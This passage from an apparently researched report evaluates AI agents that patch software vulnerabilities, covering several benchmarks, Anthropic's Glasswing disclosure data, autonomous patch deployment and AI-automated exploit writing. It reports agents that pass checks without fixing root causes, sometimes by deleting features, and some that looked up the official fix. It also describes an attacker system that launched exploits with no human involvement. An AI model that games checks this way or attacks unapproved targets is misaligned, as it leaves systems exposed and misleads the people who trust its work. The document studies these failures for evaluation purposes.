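As in CyberGym-E2E, the flaws are historical, so a model may have memorised the fixes. Shen and colleagues built a similarity score that compares the changed code, its structure and the flow of data around it, ignoring comments and wording. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the developers' own. On SEC-bench, 22.0% to 27.7% of the patches from three agents exceeded this threshold. When the same models were given only the flawed piece of code and no tools, 8.3% to 13.0% of their patches did.

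These figures are weaker evidence of memorisation than they look. The researchers checked the score against human judgments of whether two patches were similar, not whether a model had memorised one. An agent with the whole codebase and a PoC may write the developers' fix more often because it understands the flaw better, and many fixes are a single obvious check. Still, a benchmark has to rule out memorisation, and PatchBench does so fairly convincingly. Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into the newest compatible version of the project, then renamed variables and restructured the surrounding code until the old patch no longer fitted. The share of patches above the threshold dropped to between 0% and 1.4%.

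They also wrote or corrected a reference patch for every task by hand, because developers' patches can be wrong too. For example, in the graphics library Skia, the recorded fix for a memory flaw only changed how the test program interpreted its input, which stopped the PoC from working but left the flaw in place.

To grade a patch, the researchers fuzz the flawed program for ten minutes with a tool that stays close to the PoC's path, and for another ten with an ordinary fuzzer. The first method typically produced 33 new crashing inputs per flaw and the second only four. They then run every input on the flawed program and on the version with the reference patch. Inputs that crash only the flawed program go into the crashing set, and inputs that crash neither go into the ordinary set. An agent's patch has to meet four conditions:

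- No input in the crashing set causes a memory error.
- No input in the ordinary set causes one either.
- On ordinary inputs, the program's output matches that of the reference version.
- The program passes every project test that the reference version passes.

### What 11 agents achieved

Eight of the 11 agents combine a general programming tool with a model. The other three are the top systems from the AI Cyber Challenge: Team Atlanta's Atlantis, Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck. Shen and colleagues ran all three with current models. Each agent had a budget of $5 per task, except Atlantis, which had $20 because it runs four groups of agents at once. The "intended behaviour" column below covers the last three conditions.

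| Agent | Stopped the original PoC | Stopped all crashing inputs | Kept intended behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
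| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

The top three agents stopped over 97% of the PoCs, but only a little over half of their patches passed every check. On average, the PoC-only score was 1.83 times the full score. The PoC-only score also ranked the agents badly. GPT-5 stopped far more PoCs than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks, so a buyer comparing products by revalidation rate could easily choose the worse one.

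The agents all failed the same 67 tasks. At least one agent solved each of the other 146, or 69%, only ten points more than Codex solved alone. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit to $25, Codex's score rose only slightly, levelling off at 61.5%. Lifting the limit had made a large difference to finding flaws in CyberGym-E2E, so a bigger budget seems to help agents find flaws more than it helps them fix them.

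The most common mistake was adding a narrow guard near the crash, as in the mruby example. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check, 41 did this. Other patches prevented the crash but changed the program's results. In Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop in a way that changed the shape of the returned model. Some agents removed the feature altogether. Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, which identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Agents made these mistakes even though they were instructed to fix the root cause and keep the program working.

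Without the check that compares outputs, the average score would have been 8.1 points higher. To see whether the check was rejecting good patches, the researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only that check and found that none had properly fixed the flaw.

PatchBench probably understates how well agents fix typical flaws, because it contains only flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. About three in ten flaws in SEC-bench were of this kind. But PatchBench's checks also let some bad patches through. Shen and colleagues reviewed the Codex patches that passed every check by hand and found that 7.1% left part of the root cause in place. Counting those as failures would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%.

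### Tests that developers wrote with the real fix

PVBench, a benchmark published in March 2026 by Yu, Shi and colleagues in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, checks behaviour more simply than PatchBench, which needs a reference patch and a good deal of fuzzing. When developers fix a flaw, they often turn the PoC into a permanent test that specifies what the program should do with that input. PVBench contains 209 flaws from 20 projects, each with such a test, which the agents never see.

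One flaw made PHP's range function, which lists the numbers or letters between two end points, crash when given the number 9.9 and the text "0". PHP's documentation allows this mixture, and the function should have returned ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. PHP's developers corrected the faulty condition, while an AI-written patch made the function reject anything that wasn't text. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but only the developers' patch returned the ten numbers.

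Yu and colleagues ran three repair systems on two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and tried each of the six combinations five times on every flaw. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the proof-of-concept exploit and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new test. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the combinations.

A developer's test can be too strict. For one flaw in Python, for example, the test requires a particular type of error, so a patch that safely rejects the input with another type would fail. Some of the 42.3% of patches that failed may therefore be harmless. The tests can also be too lenient. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that passed and judged 74% equivalent to the developers' own. Another 16% were correct but slower or clumsier, and 10% only bypassed a check. If that 10% are also counted as errors, only 1,530 of the original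 2,952 patches, or 52%, were both safe and faithful to the developers' intentions.

Failures were concentrated in particular flaws. For 28% of the flaws, some patches passed the basic tests but none passed the new test. For 31%, every patch that passed the basic tests also passed the new one. For a flaw in the first group, asking the system to try again will probably give the hospital another wrong patch that looks right. Flaws with a standard remedy were among the most likely to get such patches. For example, when a program crashes because it tries to use an empty address (a null pointer), the usual remedy is to add a check just before the crash. The check is easy to write but often leaves the cause of the empty address unresolved.

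The models tested in PVBench are old, but a newer test gave a similar result. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes work at Northwestern University on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. Claude Opus 4.7's fixes stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time, so about a third of the fixes that stopped the crash failed those tests.

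The Northwestern team also showed how much such scores depend on the set-up. Some agents found the official fix on the web or in the project's history. The benchmark also marked a correct fix as a failure because a test the agent added conflicted with the maintainers' test file. Telling the agents how to build and test the program raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. PatchBench's instructions did not include a command for running the project's tests, so its agents might have done better in a well-prepared development environment.

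### Asking experts to judge the cause

Kumushi, a patching system from Arizona State University, tries to solve the mruby problem by finding the cause of a crash before writing a patch. Wang, Basque and colleagues, a different group from CyberGym's, presented it in May 2026 in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*. Kumushi fuzzes the program for 12 hours to find other inputs that cause a crash, and records which functions run each time. It combines these records with the crash report and static analysis, then gives the model the 20 most suspicious functions.

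The ranking favours functions that several independent kinds of evidence point to. If each kind of evidence gives a function a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the combined score is

*s* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

A function that scores 0.85 for appearing on the crash stack and 0.95 for its part in allocating and freeing the memory involved gets a combined score of 1 − 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.9925. More evidence of the same kind adds much less, because it may only repeat information the model already has.

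The researchers compared Kumushi with Codex on 178 flaws, using GPT-5.2 for both. A patch had to stop the PoC, pass the project's tests, and stop every crashing variant found in 12 hours of fuzzing. Kumushi's patches passed all three automatic checks for 152 flaws, and Codex's did for 153.

Graduate students in software security then graded the 305 patches, three to each patch, without knowing which system had written them. They judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's patches and 77.8% of Codex's fixed the root cause, a difference that could be due to chance. When they directly compared the patches for the 144 flaws that both systems had patched, they preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and called 37 a tie. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

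The more important result for exploit revalidation is that 57 of the 305 patches (19%) treated only the symptom, even though they had already passed far more testing than a rerun of the PoC. Pairs of graders agreed on 81% to 86% of these classifications, so the grading is imperfect, but that is too much agreement for the 19% to be mostly noise.

Finding the right cause didn't guarantee a good patch. For a flaw in the audio library libsndfile, Codex worked out that the program should reject files with an inconsistent block size. After reading more of the code, it dropped most of that idea and added a guard where the program crashed. In another mruby flaw, the mistake was again in the compiler and the crash in the virtual machine. None of Kumushi's evidence connected the two, and it only added a guard. Codex wrote a small tool to decode the compiler's instructions, saw that one jump led to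 the wrong place, and fixed the compiler. Kumushi also cost $4.02 per flaw on average, compared with $0.86 for Codex, and made more unrelated changes to the code.

### The contest's flaws, a year apart

In their study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues audited patches that had passed every automatic check and judged 16% to 38% of them semantically incorrect, depending on the system. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst result, correctly fixing 33 of the contest's 63 planted flaws.

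Members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, repeated the test in February 2026 with ten combinations of programming tool and model (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). Each agent received the code, a PoC and the crash report, and had three attempts to write a patch that stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests. The team then examined all 630 results by hand.

| | 2025 baseline | Weakest in 2026 | Best in 2026 |
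|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly fixed, out of 63 | 33 | about 36 | about 45 |
| Share of passing patches that were correct | about 62% | about 60% | about 80% |

The best agents improved on both measures. The weakest fixed a few more flaws than the 2025 system, but patches that passed the automatic checks were no more reliable than before. The second row should matter most to a hospital that relies on those checks, because the hospital would notice patches that fail them but could miss faulty patches that pass.

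The reviewers found 145 incorrect patches among those that had passed, and some had more than one problem. The most common problem, with 55 cases, was that the patch changed the program's normal behaviour. For example, several agents added a sensible check but made the function return early, skipping work it still had to do. In 38 cases the agent had treated a symptom rather than the cause, and in 28 its guard was in the right place but too weak.

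Other mistakes showed that the agents didn't understand which inputs the program could trust. A flaw in Wireshark came from trusting a length that an attacker could write into a network packet, and many agents' patches still relied on that length. For a variant of the Log4j flaw, many agents limited lookups to a few approved protocols, but the correct fix was to disable lookups. Rerunning the original exploit wouldn't necessarily expose either mistake.

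As a remedy, Team Atlanta also collected passing patches from several agents and asked another model to choose the best one, without telling it which were correct. This usually matched or beat the best single agent, and choosing from three candidates worked about as well as choosing from ten. It probably works because a patch that only adds a narrow guard looks suspicious next to one that removes the cause. But it can't help when every candidate is wrong, as happened with more than a quarter of the flaws in PVBench.

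Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences between agents mean little. The flaws also covered a range of ordinary cases, and the team didn't select them for being hard to fix.

### The dispute over FLAWED

Security researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, deliberately chose difficult cases. They took six serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026, in software including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet write in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that each official fix had to involve several files, functions or paths through the code. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

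The researchers tested both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 under three sets of conditions, from a single attempt to free exploration, with nine prompts for each flaw. They ran each combination 20 times, which produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, and graded the other 6,080.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results as revised on October 26:

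| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were still fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for Java programs, both models often wrote patches that blocked the known attack by altering certain characters in the user's input. These patches left in place the unsafe component that interpreted the input, and a different input might still reach it.

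Critics raised several objections, including one about the prompts. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises a review by Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to test its work. 1Password replied that developers do give agents mistaken information, and that it wanted to measure the effect. That is reasonable to study, but the 26.0% figure depends on how many bad prompts the researchers included, so it is a poor estimate of how agents perform in practice. 1Password's separate results are more useful, with 31% clean fixes under carefully checked guidance and 15% under wrong guidance.

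The size of that effect is uncertain. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a very hostile critique, cites the original paper for a figure of 65.0% with correct guidance, rather than 31%. Neither account explains the difference, though both give about 15% for wrong guidance. If 65% is closer to the truth, the instructions caused most of the failures.

Trail of Bits also objected that the researchers used only default reasoning settings, not the highest available. Higher settings might well have helped. Extra spending produced only a small gain in PatchBench, which suggests that higher settings wouldn't have closed the gap, but Shen and colleagues also kept reasoning effort at a medium level, so their result is inconclusive on this point.

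A third objection is that nobody gave the same six flaws to human programmers under the same conditions. Without that comparison, flyingpenguin argues, a clean-fix rate of 26% can't show that AI is worse than people. In the Linux case, the maintainers' first fix contained a new error, which they corrected in the next change. The objection is correct, although one bad human patch doesn't establish a rate either. FLAWED can show that AI-written fixes for such flaws need checking, but not that human-written fixes are safe to leave unchecked.

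The grading is a more serious weakness. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 graded their own and each other's patches, and 1Password averaged the grades. flyingpenguin notes that, by the paper's own account, the automated grades agreed with human review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the maintainers' first Linux fix as correct, so they caught only 24 of the 248 patches that repeated its error. For the Chrome flaw, they accepted many patches that only moved the problem elsewhere.

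flyingpenguin concludes that the report is false. But these two known errors both made the models look better than they were, so correcting them would lower the clean-fix rate, while fairer prompts would raise it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

The 1Password paper shows other signs of haste. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, lists arithmetic errors and points out that the paper claims there was very little earlier work, although Meta had published a benchmark for AI-written security patches. 1Password's descriptions of what it expected also differ. Mierczuk and his co-authors wrote that they had expected the models to fail often, with failures or new flaws in more than 30% of cases, whereas the revised page gives the hypothesis that they would usually succeed, at a rate above 67%.

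In its own count, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit 1Password had supplied, after excluding cases where an agent seemed to have used the official fix. Trail of Bits wasn't neutral, since it worked with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a project whose patches FLAWED had criticised. But it acknowledges in its review that 86% is an upper limit and that blocking one exploit isn't a full repair, as Wheeler also stresses.

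The 86% and 1Password's figures are therefore compatible. By 1Password's grading, 46.1% of patches removed the flaw, with or without side effects. The 40-point difference is only a rough guide, because the counts cover different sets of patches and the grades are unreliable. But Shen and colleagues found the same kind of gap between stopping a known attack and removing the flaw behind it.

In its October revision, 1Password kept its main figures but acknowledged that its choice of constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce". It proposes to test next whether stronger verification changes the results, and it has released all 6,480 patches so that others can regrade them. Until someone does, FLAWED provides good evidence that models often fail at complicated repairs, especially when they start from a wrong explanation, but not a reliable estimate of how often they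 fail.

### What one exploit can certify

A fix has failed if the PoC still works afterward, so rerunning the PoC is an effective filter. In PatchBench, this would have caught more than half of RoboDuck's attempts. It is harder to judge how much to trust a patch that passes.

| Study | What the patches had passed | Stricter check | Share then judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBench | Original PoC | More crashing inputs, ordinary inputs, project tests | 39% for Codex, 45% on average |
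| PVBench | Original PoC, existing tests | Developers' new test | 42% |
| Team Atlanta, 2026 | Original PoC, existing tests | Manual review | 20% to 40% |
| Kumushi study | Original PoC, existing tests, 12 hours of fuzzing | Expert grading | 15% for Kumushi, 22% for Codex |

The studies used different flaws and models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But in every study, a substantial share of the passing patches were wrong, and automated checks stronger than those most products advertise didn't bring that share close to zero.

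In PatchBench, of every 100 Codex patches that stopped the original PoC, about 16 still let a similar input crash the program. Another 23 stopped all the crashing inputs but failed a check on the program's behaviour. The other 61 passed every check, although about four of them still left part of the cause in place. An attacker who varies the known exploit could benefit from the patches that still allow crashes, while those that failed the behaviour check would mostly cause trouble for the hospital's own staff and patients.

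A pass means so little partly because the agent has usually seen the test. It can rerun the PoC after each edit and stop at the first patch that works, so the final revalidation confirms only that the agent followed its procedure. Testing the patch on crashing inputs that the agent has never seen gives much better evidence. PatchBench found dozens of crashing inputs per flaw in 20 minutes of fuzzing. A team could generate them before the repair begins and keep them from the agent.

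Outside a benchmark there is no reference patch, so it is harder to check that the patched program still works. Shen and colleagues suggest running the old and patched versions on ordinary inputs and comparing their outputs. This would catch a patch that rejects every large X-ray. But sometimes a correct patch should change the output, as in mruby, so a person would have to decide which differences are intended.

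Passing the test is stronger evidence that a fix works when the hospital installs the thumbnail project's official update. The project's developers have already judged the patch correct, so the test only has to show that the update took effect.

One failed exploit may therefore be enough to close a ticket for a well-known vendor patch, but for new source code it is a reason to start reviewing the patch. Codex could have merged nearly all of its wrong patches in PatchBench under a rule that lets an agent merge its own fix whenever the exploit fails.

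## Records of systems in use

Companies that run these systems on real software publish counts of flaws reported, fixes merged and updates rolled back, and they usually do the counting themselves. The most detailed record comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a similar model. About 50 partners use it to search their own software for flaws, and Anthropic searches open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can check only the open-source results, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing them.

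By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. On May 22 it had listed 1,596 vulnerabilities and 97 patches, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Coopersmith notes that "disclosed" here means reported to the maintainers, not made public. The November figures show where findings accumulate:

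| Step | Who does it | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect a flaw | Claude | 37,966 |
| Review the finding | Outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirm that the flaw is real | Outside security firms | 6,009 |
| Report it after review | Outside security firms | 1,862 |
| Report it without that review | Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Acknowledge the report | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Release a patch | Maintainers | 629 |

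According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the first row covers every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude found, before anyone checked it. Six outside firms then try to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report. They had reviewed only 17% of the findings by November, and Anthropic says this human work is the limiting step. Confirmed flaws can also wait a long time to be reported. Some of the 4,147 that the firms had confirmed but not reported may be already known or unlikely to be fixed, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

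Maintainers also have limited capacity. In May, some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were already handling many poor AI-generated reports from others. Anthropic's policy is generally to publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch. Suppose the thumbnail project receives 40 valid reports in one week and its volunteers can fix two a week. They will have fixed about 26 after 90 days, and unless Anthropic waits longer, attackers will be able to read about the other 14.

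Slower reporting also carries a risk, because somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck identified 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The other finders were evidently willing to help, but an attacker would have kept the flaws secret.

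### How to read the number of patches

The 629 known patches amount to 12% of the reported flaws, but the rest aren't all real flaws that maintainers have failed to fix. Many of the reports were recent. In early September, Garrity counted about 2,300 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger listed as reported or fixed, so roughly half of November's total was probably less than two months old. Maintainers also fix some flaws without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic has to use Claude to look for those fixes. Some of the reports that skipped outside review will be false alarms that never need a patch.

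Recent reporting can't explain all the unpatched flaws. By November 2, maintainers had known about the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 for more than five months. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws in that group, 61% of the group would still have no known fix. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three known patches a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even with no new reports, though silent fixes and false alarms would reduce the number left to patch.

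Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. The average presumably covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the other 455 flaws and can make patching look faster than it is.

Organisations that fix their own code seem to be much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that customers of Claude Security, its commercial scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. It attributes the difference mainly to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Neither count comes with an independent check of whether the patches were semantically correct.

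Anthropic also counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not users have installed it. Since the maintainers are responsible for these fixes, the Glasswing record provides evidence mostly about finding flaws, and little about whether AI-written patches work.

### What critics questioned

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected on June 8 that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." He raised the lack of patches only 17 days after Anthropic published its first counts, when many of the reports were still within the 90-day window.

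The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly solves this by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. When Anthropic later reveals a finding, anyone can check that it matches the hash. This prevents Anthropic from rewriting a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that a hidden finding is real. It also doesn't cover the roughly 30,000 findings that aren't in the ledger.

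VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has checked the ledger several times. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed, while the headline count on Anthropic's dashboard was 629. Poireault (2026) reported the lower figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck also criticised Anthropic for recording just 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's analysis with the dashboard and concluded that part of the criticism was right and part relied on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support.

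The most likely reason for part of the gap is that Anthropic reveals details only when a flaw's disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. But Anthropic doesn't reconcile the two numbers on the dashboard, and until it does, outsiders can confirm the smaller one much more easily than the larger.

Another dispute is over accuracy. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, and VulnCheck asks how this fits with the 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the ledger. Duplicates don't contradict the rate, because Anthropic counts a real flaw as a true positive even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The rate measures how often Claude was right that a flaw existed, not how often a report was useful. It also doesn't cover the 63% of reports that the firms didn't review.

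According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. At most 44% were therefore valid, which is far below 94.2% but far above the under 5% that curl's volunteers had been getting from reports in general. VulnCheck's complaint that the scanner moves the work of validation to maintainers is still fair, since they had to read and reject those 19 reports.

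Severity ratings differ even more. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving the same rating to 88% of 1,868 flaws. But that group is less than a third of the confirmed flaws, and Anthropic prioritises serious ones for reporting, so the flaws that the firms downgraded may be under-represented. In May, when the sample was broader, the firms also gave a high or critical rating to 69% of the valid flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. The hospital should give the most weight to the maintainers' ratings, because they know best how people use their program and which parts an attacker can reach.

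VulnCheck also found that 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, credit Anthropic, and that attackers had exploited only two of them. The low number is only weak evidence that the findings don't matter, because attackers exploit few published flaws of any kind and the project is meant to fix flaws before attackers find them.

### Fixes that came with engineers

In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, in which engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws and then help maintainers fix them. In the first week, the engineers opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 (58%), according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. The engineers also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were closed with a fix by the end of the week. These counts exclude most private reports.

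The 58% and Anthropic's 12% measure different things. Maintainers in Patch the Planet had agreed to take part, and the merged pull requests included new tests, scanning tools and features as well as security fixes. Trail of Bits had also cleared the schedules of dozens of its engineers. The result suggests that maintainers will accept AI-assisted changes quickly when experts have checked them, but it doesn't show how many they would accept from an agent working alone.

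Maintainers wrote some of the fastest fixes. After Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, the library's maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Without guidance, the models tended to rate every flaw as critical, but the security documentation of pyca, a group of cryptography projects, greatly reduced false positives. A project that wants fewer bad reports could start by documenting what it does and doesn't consider a vulnerability.

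The published counts for Google's and OpenAI's own products are older and less detailed. When Popa and Flynn introduced CodeMender in October 2025, they reported that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers had reviewed each patch first. When OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026, it reported findings instead of fixes. In 30 days, the product had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Neither company's count shows how often customers let the system act without approval.

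### Forty million automatic patches

The largest published record of systems acting without human approval covers the deployment of patches written by other companies. Qualys' *The Post-Mythos Playbook*, a marketing document from May 2026, reports more than 150 million patch deployments in 12 months. More than 40 million of these were autonomous, and Qualys rolled back less than 0.1%.

A rate of 0.1% would still allow 40,000 rollbacks. At that rate, a hospital with 2,000 computers that each receive 50 patches a year would have up to 100 rollbacks a year, or about two a week. That may be acceptable on office laptops, since a rollback is supposed to limit the damage. It would be much less acceptable if several of them affected the patient portal, and the overall rate doesn't show which machines were rolled back.

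More importantly, a rollback happens only when a person or an automated check detects a problem. If an update stops the billing system from sending some invoices, the hospital may find out a month later and correct the settings by hand. If an update breaks a machine and staff have to reinstall everything, they may never record it as a rollback. If a patch fails to install, the machine keeps working but stays vulnerable. The 0.1% may exclude all of these cases.

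Qualys also doesn't give a rate for the other 110 million or so deployments. A comparison would have to account for the type of patch, because customers probably automate the easy ones first. Without that comparison, the figure is reasonable evidence that routine patches rarely cause trouble that staff notice, but it can't show whether removing the approval made deployment safer or less safe.

The same document reports that TruConfirm has run more than 8 million exploit tests with "zero disruption". The result is encouraging for a tool that tests live machines, but it has a similar weakness, because an administrator may not connect a server crash to a test that ran an hour earlier.

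### Attacks before the patch

The argument for faster defence draws on a statistic from Mandiant's annual report for 2026, which Czarniak cites. The mean time to exploit, measured from the release of a patch to the first known attack, has fallen from minus one day in 2024 to minus seven days.

A negative mean is possible because some flaws are zero-days, which Google Cloud defines as flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is public. Qualys attributes the latest fall to a larger number of zero-days. It also gives a median time to exploit of 18 days, which is consistent with a negative mean. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 160 days before its patch and four others 5, 18, 40 and 62 days after theirs. The median is 18 days, but the one early attack brings the mean down to −7. The mean alone therefore doesn't support Czarniak's interpretation that attackers "often" strike a week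 before a patch exists.

The two kinds of attack call for different defences. For the flaw that attackers used 160 days early, the hospital would have needed either someone to discover it sooner, which is the purpose of Glasswing and Patch the Planet, or a mitigation that didn't depend on anyone knowing about it. Anthropic recommends mitigations of this kind, such as safer default settings, a second login factor and detailed logs. Czarniak also recommends keeping administrators' login pages off the public internet and dividing the internal network into small zones, so that an intruder on the portal's server can't easily reach the X-ray archive.

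A hospital that installed every patch within three days would have been protected against the other four flaws before the first known attack on each. Qualys reports a median of 67 days to fix a flaw, and a hospital that took that long would have patched all four only after those attacks.

### Attacks built from the patch

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had begun to automate turning published patches into exploits. Google's researchers had found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the system compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

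This is good evidence that such attacks happen, but not that they are common or usually succeed. Google found one server, and a comment in its settings described the system as a pilot. The server held stolen data, but also ordinary tools for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, so the data may have been stolen without the AI-written exploits.

Google's wider figures suggest that attackers are making more use of patched flaws. Greig reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the rise to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". But zero-days had also increased by August, when Google counted 22, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, according to Markovic. That average comes to about 96 a year, so if the two counts are comparable,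 about three quarters of the flaws exploited in 2025 were attacked before a patch was available.

The number of flaws doesn't indicate the number of victims, and the same flaw can be dangerous both before a patch exists and after disclosure. In August, for example, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management software before any patch existed. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. A campaign that began four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations, probably also with AI-written exploits (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). An early mitigation would have helped against the first attacks, and deploying a fix within three days would have helped against the later campaign.

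When defenders find a flaw, attackers may still exploit it before customers install the patch. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, which became public in February. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more within a week. The flaw was still worth finding, since attackers might have found it first. But each patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, so a programme that produces thousands of patches may leave customers who install them slowly worse off for a while.

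Open-source projects have even less time, because their fixes are often public before the release. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an article in which Anil Madhavapeddy argues that agents can turn such clues into exploits. This weakens embargoes, in which the people who know about a flaw keep quiet until a fix is ready. Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster, but maintainers have asked for more time.

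Markovic reports that defenders also face many AI-written exploits that don't work. These can distort a ranking that gives weight to the existence of a PoC, as Mandiant's sample formula does. A fake PoC could move a minor flaw ahead of a serious one unless the hospital tests the exploit in a sandbox first.

Attacks within four days of disclosure are a strong argument for deploying fixes faster, but only a partial argument for removing human approval. If approval takes 12 hours of a 67-day process, removing it still leaves more than 66 days. Qualys doesn't break down its 67-day median, so the figure doesn't show how much of the delay comes from waiting for approval. A hospital can measure its own approval delay from its tickets. If most of the total delay comes from finding the affected machines, testing the update or waiting for a maintenance window, automating those steps would speed up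 the fix more than removing approval would.

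## Incidents in which software acted without approval

Waiting for approval gives attackers more time, but software that acts without approval can also do damage. The most detailed accounts come from tests of AI models' hacking skills, in which models attacked real people and companies outside the test. These cases are relevant to remediation because exploit validation also involves giving an agent a target and the means to attack it, and relying on a sandbox to contain the attack.

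### Attacks that left the test

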